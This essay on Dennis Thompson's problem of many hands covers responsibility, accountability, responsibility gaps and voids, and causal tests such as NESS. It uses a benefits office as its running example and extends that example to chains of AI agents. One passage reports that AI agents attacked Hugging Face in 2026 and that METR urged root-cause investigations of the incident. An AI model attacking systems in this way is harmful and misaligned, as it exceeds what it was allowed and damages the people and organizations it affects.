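# The problem of many hands: tracing an organization's decisions to reasons and agents

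## Who decided, who is to blame, and why it was done

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Dennis Thompson, a Harvard scholar of political ethics, named it in a 1980 article on public officials. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) lists uses of the idea in engineering, health care, company management, the law of war and computing. The problem arises wherever an organization divides a decision among several people. A related difficulty is that an inquirer may know everyone who took part in a decision and still be unable to say why the organization made it. Groups of AI programs that pass work to one another now raise both difficulties.

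### A benefits office stops a payment

Suppose a benefits office pays a weekly allowance to a mother with two children. Its rules require it to stop the payment if a partner lives in the home, the partner earns more than a fixed limit, and no exemption applies. Three officers read the file and record a yes or no on each of these three conditions, and the office goes by the majority on each. A manager looks over the resulting sheet and signs the order to stop the payment. A letter-writing unit, which receives the order but not the file, then chooses standard paragraphs for a letter to the family.

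The mother, her lawyer or an auditor may now want to know who contributed to the decision, who is responsible for it, and what its rationale was. The rationale is the set of considerations that together support the decision and on which the office actually based it.

A person contributes to an outcome by helping to cause it. The officers and the manager contributed to the stopped payment, and so did people who never saw the file, such as the payroll clerk who supplied the partner's wage figure. A person is also responsible for the outcome if they contributed knowingly and freely enough to earn credit or blame. Thompson's test, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome and that the person acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* draws the same distinction for groups,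 separating causal responsibility for a harm from the blameworthiness that people ascribe for having caused it.

Suppose the wage on file belonged to another man with the same name. The office's log records everyone who handled the file, including the officer who entered the figure. But whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and on whether a competent officer would have checked the date of birth. The log also lists only names and times, not the reason the payment stopped.

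The manager's case is different. She saw the sheet, she had the power to refuse, and nobody forced her to sign, so an inquiry might well hold her responsible on those facts alone. But the family would still not know what evidence led the officers to conclude that a partner lived in the home, or whether they considered the exemption for carers.

An archive may also keep the rationale for a decision, including the findings and the evidence for them, but lose the names of the people involved. The mother can then dispute each finding on appeal without learning who made it. If all three findings were correct, there may be nobody to blame, but she still has good reason to ask why her money stopped.

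Inquiries often treat these questions together. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who describes holding someone to account as establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and assessing both conduct and the reasons given for it. But an investigator may want only one of the answers. Thompson argues that those who redesign an organization after a failure need to know who did what, even if they don't intend to punish anyone, because otherwise they cannot tell which post to change.

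### Reasons that justify, reasons that move, and mere causes

The question "Why did the office stop the payment?" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an act, reasons that motivated the person who did it, and reasons that only explain it. The entry reports the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that justifying and motivating reasons are the same sort of thing, and that people use a single notion of a reason to answer two different questions.

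A justifying reason is usually taken to be a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone thought of it. If a well-paid partner does live in the home and no exemption applies, those facts justify the stop under the office's rules, even if the officers decided by tossing a coin. This doesn't establish that the rules are fair. A justifying reason can also be outweighed by a stronger reason against the act, as when a joke is funny but would embarrass somebody present.

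A motivating reason is a consideration that a person took to favour an act and acted on. The encyclopedia's example is a government that taxes sugary drinks. The government may have introduced the tax because it may help to reduce child obesity. But ministers who hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks may have backed it partly or wholly to benefit their investment. The effect on obesity favours the tax in either case. In the benefits office, the manager may sign because she accepts the three findings, or because her branch is behind on its savings target. In the second case, the findings would not be her motivating reason, even if they are true and the letter recites them.

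A decision can also have causes that nobody treated as reasons. Othello's jealousy helps to explain why he kills Desdemona, but the reason he acts on is her supposed infidelity. Many causes of an office's decisions are of this kind. Suppose the scanner copied only the front of each form, and the mother had ticked the box for carers on the back. The missing page helps to explain why the officers found no exemption, but no officer weighed it or could have offered it as a reason for stopping the payment.

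Desdemona was faithful, so Othello acted on a falsehood, and officers can do the same. If the partner moved out in March and the officers believed in May that he still lived there, the office acted partly on the false consideration that "a partner lives in the home". A rationale can therefore be complete and still fail to justify the decision. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses. An office that shows its findings to be correct offers a justification, because it shows that the stop was right. An officer who shows that she reasonably relied on an out-of-date register offers an excuse, because she concedes that the stop was wrong but argues that she should not bear the blame, or not all of it.

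A rationale is a set of considerations because one alone rarely justifies a decision. In the encyclopedia's household example, having no time to vacuum later is a reason to vacuum now only if the house needs it. Likewise, a high wage is a reason to stop the family's payment only if the earner lives in the home, and even both facts together are not enough if an exemption applies. Someone who knows only one of the three findings knows part of the rationale, but that part does not support the decision by itself.

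### Responsibility and accountability

Accountability is a duty to answer for an outcome, or exposure to sanctions for it. People often use the word interchangeably with "responsibility". Thompson separates the two but allows that they overlap in many contexts. Bovens (2007) writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that several languages, including French, German and Japanese, have no exact equivalent for "accountability" and do not separate it from responsibility.

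Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal; bad publicity can be enough. Publishing information alone does not meet this definition. If the benefits office puts all its decision sheets online but nobody has the standing to question them, the office is transparent but not accountable.

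A person can be accountable for the stopped payment without being responsible for it. The director of the office may have to explain the decision to a parliamentary committee even though she never heard of the family. Conversely, an officer who knowingly left the carers' box unread is responsible, but if he has since retired, there may be no forum that can call him to account. Such turnover is normal in public bodies. Much of what an organization does comes from what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", because officials bring in their own rules and leave before the results appear.

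He lists four ways in which a forum can proceed when many people had a hand in the conduct:

- Corporate accountability: the forum addresses the organization itself. The benefits office repays the family, and no one has to work out which official did what.
- Hierarchical accountability: the person at the top answers to the outside world for everyone, then calls the manager to account, who calls the officers.
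- Collective accountability: the forum may pick any member and hold that person accountable for the whole. Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern moral and legal practice, except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.
- Individual accountability: each official answers for his or her own contribution. Bovens considers this far more adequate morally, because sanctions can then be proportionate.

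Only individual accountability requires the forum to find out what each person contributed. With the other three, the forum can first decide who must answer, then settle blame later or not at all.

### The same office run by AI agents

An office could also give this work to software built on a language model, a program that a developer has trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. An instance is one run of a model. Each instance has its own context, which is the text available to it during the run: its instructions, the documents it has opened and what it has written so far. The instance ends when the run ends, but the model remains and can run again, with many instances running at the same time.

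An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps toward a goal. The tools might let it search a register, open a file or send a letter. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A chain of agents is a group of AI agents that pass tasks and results to one another to produce one outcome, even if some of them work side by side. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator is a lead agent that splits a user's question, starts other agents that search at the same time, each in its own context, and builds an answer from the condensed findings they return.

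Chains of thought and transcripts can help people find out afterwards what happened. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A transcript is the stored record of an agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs, so it includes the chain of thought if the operator has kept it. When users complained that agents were missing obvious information, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools until they recorded the agents' steps in full.

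Now suppose the benefits office runs on agents. An orchestrator receives the family's file and starts three agents, one to establish whether a partner lives in the home, one to compare the partner's earnings with the limit, and one to check the exemptions. Each agent makes only one of the three findings that each human officer used to make. It reads the records it needs and returns its finding with a line or two of explanation. If all three conditions hold, the orchestrator enters the order to stop the payment. A letter agent then receives the order and the short findings and writes to the mother. All five agents may be instances of one model. A human director still heads the office but hasn't read the file, the findings, the order or the letter.

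The mother's three questions apply here too. An account of who contributed would list the five instances, the staff who wrote their instructions, and the developer who trained the model. Whether anyone but those people can be responsible is contested. Accountability is easier to assign, at least in some jurisdictions. In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do whether or not they follow it, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

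The difference between a reason and a mere cause also carries over. In 2026, after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask how an agent's reasoning developed during the incident and, separately, whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, had strengthened the misbehaviour. In the benefits office, the agent that checks exemptions might have learned in training to skip the last page of long forms. That habit would help to explain why it missed the carers' box, even if its chain of thought never mentioned the page.

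## Thompson's problem of many hands

Thompson first set out the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Philosophers had recently begun to apply moral principles to people in public office, and many of them discussed "dirty hands", the possibility that an official must sometimes do what would be wrong in private life. Thompson's phrase "many hands" alludes to theirs. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004), a reprint of the article, he complains that the official in these discussions is usually a "lonely leader" who gathers the information, agonizes over it and acts alone, although few people in a modern government work that way.

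Thompson argues that moral principles can guide or condemn officials only if we can say which official did what. But many officials contribute to a government policy in different ways. One drafts it, another supplies the figures, a minister signs it, and others carry it out or keep quiet about its faults. Many of them will meet Thompson's test of responsibility only in part, so it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the policy.

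The difficulty would therefore remain even if the government kept perfect records. Thompson later described a common case in which the people who knew an agency's structure was faulty lacked the power to change it, while those with the power did not know about the fault. Even a full record of such a case would not identify anyone who had both the knowledge and the power.

### The person at the top, or everyone

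One usual response, which Thompson calls the hierarchical model, is to blame whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, names the sociologist Max Weber as the model's advocate, though the notes' host does not vouch for their accuracy. According to the notes, Thompson objects that authority in government rarely runs in a neat chain and that superiors have imperfect control over their subordinates. Applying the model therefore means blaming leaders for acts they could not have prevented.

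Leaders often seem willing to accept responsibility. An official who announces "I accept full responsibility" reassures the public that somebody is in charge and appears courageous. Thompson called this a ritual in 1980, in a passage he quoted again in 2014, and said that it often quells debate and blocks inquiry into what all the other officials did. Political leaders typically suffer little for it, though business leaders may lose more. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive of Volkswagen, resigned soon after the company's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015. But as Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* reports, he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing, which leaves open who did wrong.

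The economist John Kay defends a version of the hierarchical view. He criticized two British ministers who had distanced themselves from failures in their departments, and argued that people who run organizations should answer for acts they "neither ordered nor desired". This is plausible as a claim about accountability, since a minister can be accountable for a failure without being at fault. Thompson's objection applies when a parliament treats the minister's answer as settling who was at fault.

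The other usual response, the collective model, is to say that the process was too complicated to single anybody out, and to blame either every member of the organization or the organization itself. Thompson replies that this removes distinctions people ordinarily make. An official who fought a bad policy is less responsible for it than one who pushed it through, even though both belonged to the department that adopted it. If only the department is responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused. Thompson adds that this weakens incentives, since an official who expects the same treatment whatever she does has less reason to take care.

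### Personal responsibility

Thompson instead keeps asking about individuals. His test has two criteria. The causal criterion is whether the person helped to cause the outcome. The volitional criterion covers ignorance and compulsion and is, most generally, whether the person could have done otherwise.

Thompson calls his causal criterion "deliberately weak", as quoted in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988), a review of the book in which he revised the article. A person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. Many people can pass this test for the same outcome. In the benefits office, both the payroll clerk who sent in the wrong man's wage and the manager who signed pass it.

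A person who passes the test may therefore deserve a lot of blame or only a little. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one causal factor among many and being the factor that we cite as "the cause". To decide which factor to cite, we have to judge what we could expect of a person in that position. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig did, but if his failure was a dereliction of duty, we may rightly cite it as one of the most important causes.

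The volitional criterion, by contrast, allows for degrees. Dobel lists some ordinary judgements that Thompson defends: officials with more knowledge, access or resources to act are more responsible than those with less, and officials who ought to have known or acted because of their post are responsible too. These are degrees of moral responsibility, and Thompson does not claim that an official who is twice as much at fault owes twice the compensation, though a court might hold this.

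Responsibility also stays with a person who changes jobs, so an inquiry limited to the person's current office can miss it. Abraham Beame was mayor of New York City during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s. As Dobel recounts, Thompson does not blame Beame for the measures he had to take as mayor to control the crisis. But Beame had earlier served as the city's controller and budget director, and Thompson gives him a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that helped cause it.

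### When excuses work

To apply the criteria, Thompson collected excuses that American officials had given and asked when each should succeed. Wikisum traces the method to J. L. Austin. Some officials denied causing the outcome, and others admitted causing it but pleaded ignorance or pressure.

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in an office, because one employee can easily replace another. Suppose that five managers could sign the order to stop the family's payment and that any of them would have done so. On a strict reading of the causal test, the manager who signed was not a cause, since the payment would have stopped without her. But any of the other four could have used the same excuse, so if we accept it, nobody is responsible for an order that somebody freely signed. Thompson therefore modifies the test, following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony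 Honoré. An act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If we set aside what the other four managers would have done, the payment would not have stopped without her signature, so she was a cause.

According to Wikisum, the excuse has more force when the fault was fairly harmless or the official can add that the replacement would have done worse. Kurt Gerstein, an officer in Nazi Germany, stayed in his post to keep a worse man out of it. This is a justification in Austin's sense rather than an excuse, because Gerstein's defence is that staying was the better course. Whether it succeeds depends on what his replacement would have done and what Gerstein did while he held the post.

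Officials also say "It's not my job". Thompson usually accepts this excuse, since nobody can be to blame for every policy he or she might have influenced. His counterexample is George Ball, a senior official under President Lyndon Johnson whose formal duties concerned Western Europe. Ball became the leading opponent within the government of escalating the Vietnam War. When asked later why he had not resigned after failing to stop the escalation, he replied that Vietnam was not his job. But Johnson had made him a special adviser with a privileged part in the deliberations. Dobel takes Ball's case to show that a formal job description cannot settle whether an official is responsible. He also sees a danger in asking officials to look beyond that description. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, Oliver North and others went far outside their jobs out of moral conviction and deceived Congress.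 Dobel concludes that officials who act beyond their jobs must expose their initiatives to public deliberation and stay within the law.

Advisers have a related excuse, that they only gave advice and someone else decided. Lawyers call the later decision a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between the first person's conduct and the result. Wikisum reports that Thompson allows this excuse only in some cases, and that the adviser's culpability depends on how much influence he had. The excuse is stronger for an analyst whose memo was one of twenty than for one whose recommendations the minister always signs.

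A plea of ignorance fails if the official chose not to know, for instance to be able to deny knowledge later. It also fails if the ignorance was negligent. A senior official is negligent if she had reason to expect mistakes of that kind, even if she couldn't have foreseen the particular act of a particular subordinate. In Thompson's example, an executive whose drilling team is under strong pressure to finish quickly should expect the team to cut corners on safety. Similarly, if the director of the benefits office rewards officers for each file they close, she can't easily plead that she never imagined one of them would skip a page. How much care we demand should depend partly on how important the outcome is to society and on whether blame would deter such lapses.

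Officials who say "I had no choice" are seldom literally right. They usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. Aristotle's example is a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and we can ask whether he decided well. For Thompson, a narrow range of options doesn't eliminate responsibility, but anyone assigning blame has to specify which alternatives were realistically available. He writes that American regulators perhaps had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to make the companies spend more on safety.

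### Describing the outcome more narrowly

In April 2010, a drilling rig that BP operated in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers and starting a leak that released nearly five million barrels of crude oil. We may find nobody who meets a strict causal test for the environmental harm, but we may find several people who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Thompson mentions supervisors who ignored early warnings that key equipment, such as the device meant to prevent a blowout, might fail.

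He recommends this change of description in general. An inquiry should be as precise about what people are responsible for as about who they are. The outcome can be a continuing practice as well as a single event. For example, the benefits office scans only the front of each form, and somebody may have started that practice or let it continue.

Redescribing the outcome this way makes it easier to find responsible people, but it changes the question. A Gulf fisherman who asks who is responsible for the spill learns instead who ignored a warning about a piece of equipment. That answers his question only if the inquiry also shows that heeding the warning would have prevented or reduced the spill. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and they treat this as one side of Thompson's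 problem. So redescribing the outcome may turn a case in which no one is responsible into one in which several people are each responsible for part of it.

### Objections to the criteria

The philosopher Marion Smiley rejects the idea that criteria like Thompson's can be neutral. In her 1992 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Boundaries of Community*, she criticizes the modern notion that a person is blameworthy because of something in their free will. On her view, people judge blame from their own social and political standpoint, which includes what roles they assign to one another, whom they count as part of their community, and who has power. If she is right, two groups could read the same file from the benefits office, agree on every fact, and still blame different people. One might blame the officer who missed the carers' box, and the other the legislators who cut the office's staff.

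Thompson already grants part of this. He says that picking out "the cause" depends on what we expect of a person, and that standards of negligence depend on moral and political considerations. In *Restoring Responsibility*, he also takes no side between free will and determinism, because he thinks the problems of institutions stay much the same whichever is true. But he still needs an inquiry to establish what each official caused and knew, and Smiley's argument does not show that such findings are impossible. It applies mainly to the later step of weighing one person's fault against another's.

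Mark Bovens developed the analysis further in *The Quest for Responsibility*, a 1998 book on complex organizations, and Thompson considers Bovens's proposals consistent with his own. Bovens's four forms of accountability include a hierarchical and a collective one, which resemble the models that Thompson rejects. The two accounts conflict less than this suggests, because Bovens is describing whom a forum may call to account, and he too prefers individual accountability on moral grounds. His remark about "orphaned decisions" is harder to reconcile with Thompson's account. Beame was still in public life when the consequences of his earlier work appeared, but where officials have already left, Thompson's criteria can only be used to identify them.

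Other critics think Thompson gives organizations too small a part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether a group, as distinct from its members, can cause harm in the sense moral responsibility requires. Ludwig argues that all collective action consists of individuals each contributing to some event, so groups are not agents and cannot be ultimately responsible. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Smiley agrees that groups cannot intend things in the way the prevailing notion of moral responsibility demands. But she regards that notion as a specifically Kantian one, and sketches another that could apply to groups.

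Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether an organization is a moral agent. In either case, a court can fine a company and the public can condemn it, individual members will feel many of the consequences, and individual officials will have to carry out the reforms. He accepts that an organization may be responsible too, and objects only to holding *only* the organization responsible. This reply is effective against anyone who would do that, but it is weaker against a philosopher such as Philip Pettit, who, as Thompson notes, would hold the company responsible and also any individuals who could have refused to do the harm. A fine hurts blameless employees, which is a reason to be careful with fines but does not show that the company did nothing wrong.

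Blaming the organization is not always simple, either. In a survey experiment, the sociologists Carly Knight and Adam Goldstein gave people descriptions of corporate wrongdoing and varied how fragmented the company's structure was. When the structure was more fragmented, respondents blamed the core firm less and were less certain who was responsible. Total blame also fell, so respondents were not simply shifting it to the associated firms. Because the experiment measured respondents' judgments, it cannot show that anyone in a fragmented company was less at fault. But it suggests that when an inquirer gives up on individuals and turns to organizations, the problem of many hands can recur among them.

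Dobel also finds an inconsistency within the same 1987 book. Thompson argues there that democratic officials act for the citizens and with other people, so all citizens share the guilt when an official does wrong for the public good. Dobel replies that this spreads blame in the way Thompson condemns in the collective model. Citizens may have consented to a policy only because they trusted the person who urged it on them, as when Robert McNamara used his personal credibility to maintain support for escalation in Vietnam. Dobel argues that the blame in such a case should stay with the leader.

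### What remains after everyone has had their share

Thompson accepts that his approach has a limit. Suppose an inquiry into an oil spill or a financial crisis rejects every bad excuse and assigns each person exactly the blame he or she deserves. Thompson wrote in 2014 that the enormity of the outcome would still exceed "even the collective sum of the actions of individuals". He means that nobody could reasonably hold these people, individually or together, responsible for harm on that scale. He can't be literally subtracting fault from harm, because the two have no common unit. For the future, he proposes that organizations appoint named overseers to watch over their structure.

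Thompson's account also does not address whether anyone held the rationale for a decision, and even a complete assignment of blame would not establish this. In *Restoring Responsibility*, he does say that officials in a democracy must acknowledge their part in a decision and justify it to the people it significantly affects. But his criteria concern what each person did, what they knew or should have known, and what else they could have done.

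An inquiry into the benefits office could settle all of Thompson's questions and still not find why the office thought it should stop the payment. The manager knew the three findings but not the evidence for them. Each officer had read the evidence but did not know what the majority would conclude. Redescribing the outcome would connect one officer with the missed box and another with the wrong wage, but it would not show the office's reason.

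## Testing whether anyone is responsible for a joint outcome

When an inquiry finds no one responsible, either it overlooked someone or no one was responsible. Philosophers and computer scientists have written definitions and tests to tell the two cases apart.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap exists when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members responsible for it. This definition comes from a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and three co-authors, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They use Thompson's phrase "problem of many hands" for such cases. Thompson used the phrase more broadly, to include cases where several people are responsible but it is difficult to say who they are.

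A gap can arise because knowledge is divided among an organization's members. In a passage that Quartz quotes, van de Poel and his co-authors argue that a group may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could foresee. Suppose the payroll clerk knows that two employees share a name, and the officers know that the benefits office matches wages to partners by name alone. Neither the clerk nor the officers can foresee that the office will use the wrong man's wage, but anyone who knew both facts could. On their account, the group knew enough to be responsible, although no member did. Someone who denies that groups are agents, as Ludwig does, will reject that conclusion and so will not find a gap here.

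Van de Poel and his co-authors distinguish five senses of responsibility, and a gap can occur in each. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability are backward-looking, meaning they concern what has already happened. The other two are forward-looking. They are the obligation to make sure something happens, and the virtue of being ready to take on such obligations and use judgement in meeting them. There is a backward-looking gap if the benefits office is to blame for using the wrong wage but nobody in it is, and a forward-looking gap if the office ought to check dates of birth from now on but nobody in it has that duty.

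Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist, Doorn and colleagues (2012), in *The Problem of Many Hands: Climate Change as an Example*, count only some gaps as morally problematic. In their view, whether a gap is a problem depends on why we distribute responsibility, and so partly on which sense of responsibility we mean. Suppose everyone in the benefits office took proper care. If the purpose of blame is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it is correct to blame no one, and the gap needs no repair. But if the purpose of liability is to get the family its money back, the gap is a problem until somebody pays. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, adds that victims may find it hard to seek an apology or an explanation.

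Forward-looking gaps can produce backward-looking ones. Most philosophers hold that a person is blameworthy only if she did something wrong, and according to *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility in synthetic biology, failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility is one way of doing wrong. If nobody had the duty to check dates of birth, it is harder to show later that anybody did wrong by not checking them. An office can prevent this by giving someone the duty, but it needs a principle for choosing the person. One candidate principle in the 2015 book is to choose whoever is best placed to do the task. The reviewer objects that this person might do more good doing something else.

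### Five votes where three would do

Suppose the mother appeals, and a panel of five votes on whether to uphold the stop. Three votes are enough to uphold it. All five vote yes, and the decision is wrong.

Thompson's causal criterion is a "but for" test, and a contribution that passes it is called pivotal. Here, if any one member had voted no, the stop would still have had four votes, so nobody was pivotal. If the vote had been 3 to 2, any one of the three could have reversed the result by switching, so all three would have been pivotal. On this test, a bad decision therefore has three causes if it passes 3 to 2 and none if it passes unanimously. A member of the three-vote majority who feared blame could escape it by persuading one of the two dissenters to vote yes.

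The essay *Who is responsible* describes a more extreme case, in which villagers stone someone to death when half as many would have been enough. No single villager's stone was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of the villagers helped cause the death.

The NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually occurred and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act. The yes votes of members A, B and C were enough to uphold the stop, but those of B and C alone would not have been, so A's vote was a cause. The same reasoning applies to all five members, because each one's yes vote belongs to a set of three like this.

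| Vote | Pivotal members | Sets of exactly three yes votes | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | none | 10 | all five |
| 4 to 1 | none | 4 | the four who voted yes |
| 3 to 2 | the three who voted yes | 1 | the three who voted yes |

The test that Thompson borrowed from Hart and Honoré for the manager's signature is closely related, but it sets aside only other acts that would each have been enough on their own. It therefore doesn't work for the votes, since no single vote is enough to uphold the stop. The NESS test handles both the signature and the votes because it applies to sets of acts.

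The result also depends on whom the inquirer includes. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, illustrate this with an example from Helen Beebee. A man promises to water his neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. If his omission caused the death, then by the same reasoning the Queen of England's failure to water it seems to be a cause too. Braham and van Hees leave her off the list of participants and acknowledge that this choice already selects whose conduct we judge. Similarly, a table of the panel's votes leaves out the clerk who prepared the appeal file.

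### Voids and fragmentation

*Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, sets three conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. She must be capable of acting intentionally and telling right from wrong, her conduct must be a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and she must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made her less likely to be a cause. The alternative need not have prevented the outcome. Each member of the unanimous panel could have voted no, and her vote would then not have helped to uphold the stop. All five are therefore responsible, although none could have changed the result alone.

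Braham and van Hees call an outcome a responsibility void if no individual is responsible for it or for some feature of it. Unlike a responsibility gap, a void does not require that the group be responsible. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or at a café. Each place is equally likely, and they miss each other because they guess differently. Neither friend had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure.

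Braham and van Hees use a hiring committee to illustrate fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. The committee's votes split evenly among three candidates, and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice contributed to the tie and so to Ben's appointment. That member is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made it less likely, but not for the appointment of a man, because no other vote would have made that less likely. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature.

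Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person, whom they call a dictator, can force any outcome she likes. The proof applies to procedures with at least three possible outcomes; with two, as in the panel's vote, there are no separate features to divide. Without a dictator, procedures covered by the proof can produce voids or fragmentation, but don't do so every time. In their example, put into office terms, a committee of three rejects a claim if any member votes to reject it, refers it back if nobody votes to reject it and at least one member votes to refer it back, and approves it only if all three vote to approve. If each member expects the others to approve and all do, all three are responsible for every feature of the approval. But if one of them votes to reject, that member is responsible for the whole result, and the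 other two are responsible only for the claim not being referred back.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators. Under fragmentation, an inquirer must decide whether choosing a man matters more than choosing a social choice theorist before she can say which member deserves more blame. What people are responsible for can also fail to match their values. In Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 US presidential election, supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader together outnumbered those of George W. Bush, who carried both states. On Braham and van Hees's account, Nader's voters there were responsible for Bush's victory, because a vote for Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. Gore's voters were responsible only for Nader's defeat.

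### How common are voids?

Braham and van Hees think that Thompson was too quick to conclude that identifying who is responsible is difficult in principle, and Pettit too quick to conclude that a group can be responsible while none of its members is. We should ask whether each person could have reduced her chance of contributing to the outcome, which committee members can usually do. Much of the appearance that no one is responsible comes from asking instead whether each person could have prevented the outcome.

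Two kinds of void are still possible after this change of question. In the first, everyone has a false but justified belief. Suppose each of the five panel members votes yes as a protest, justifiably certain that the other four will vote no. The stop then passes 5 to 0. None of them thought there was any chance of contributing to that result, so none is responsible for it. If a member had thought there was even a small chance, she would be responsible. Braham and van Hees consider these conditions too peculiar to worry about in committees.

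In Pettit's example, which is of the second kind, a committee votes on several connected questions, combines the majority answers, and reaches a conclusion that every member opposes. Braham and van Hees reply that a member could have voted against her real opinion on one question to avoid contributing to the conclusion, and that there is a responsibility void only if we forbid her to do so. Their reply is plausible for politicians bargaining over a budget but less so for the officers in the benefits office, whose job is to record what they find and who would have to falsify the file to protect the family.

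The argument also assumes that the participants know what everyone can do and what would follow from each combination of acts, and are uncertain only about what the others will choose. This excludes Thompson's common case, in which the people who know of a fault are not the people who can correct it. The argument therefore shows only that voids are rare in well-informed committees. Braham and van Hees themselves find it unconvincing outside committees, where people may fail to coordinate, as the two friends did. Such failures can do serious harm. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who describes one among sharecroppers in India and argues that it is a source of poverty.

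A void is not necessarily a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* argues that when reasonable people each decide as individuals what to do, the group bears no blame beyond that of its members. The result may be a tragedy, but there is then no group-level blame to trace. The article treats cooperative settings, in which people reason about what they should do together, as a separate case.

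### Being responsible for the lack of a responsible person

A stricter test makes voids much more common. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) counts a person as responsible for a harm only if she had a course of action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. Two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river is enough to kill the fish. If they choose at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump its load, so nobody is responsible under this test, whoever dumps.

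Suppose B chooses after A and knows what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped. There is still a void, but A could have avoided it. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold A *second-order* responsible, meaning that A is responsible for nobody being responsible for the fish's death.

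Jiang and Naumov give the example of an academic conference. If a reviewer fails to review a paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement, there may be nobody responsible even at the second order. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for that situation, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* participants each act once, in a fixed sequence, every harm they could have avoided has someone responsible for it at order *n* or lower. For procedures in which people act more than once, as officials often do when handling a file, Jiang and Naumov cite an earlier proof whose limit depends on the number of ways the process can end.

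The approach identifies responsible individuals rather than only a group. Suppose there are three factories, A holds back, and B and C then dump. A standard account of group responsibility blames B and C together, which encourages each to blame the other. Jiang and Naumov hold B alone second-order responsible, because B could have left C to decide whether the fish survived.

But their result depends on the order in which people act. Suppose the appeals panel votes aloud, one at a time, and all five members say yes. Under their definitions, the first three members are third-order responsible and the last two are not responsible at any order, because the stop already had the three votes it needed before they spoke. Under Braham and van Hees's test, all five are responsible, since each could have declined to contribute. Anyone who thinks the fifth member is as blameworthy as the first therefore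 has a reason to prefer that test. It also makes factory A responsible if it dumps, without needing a second order of responsibility.

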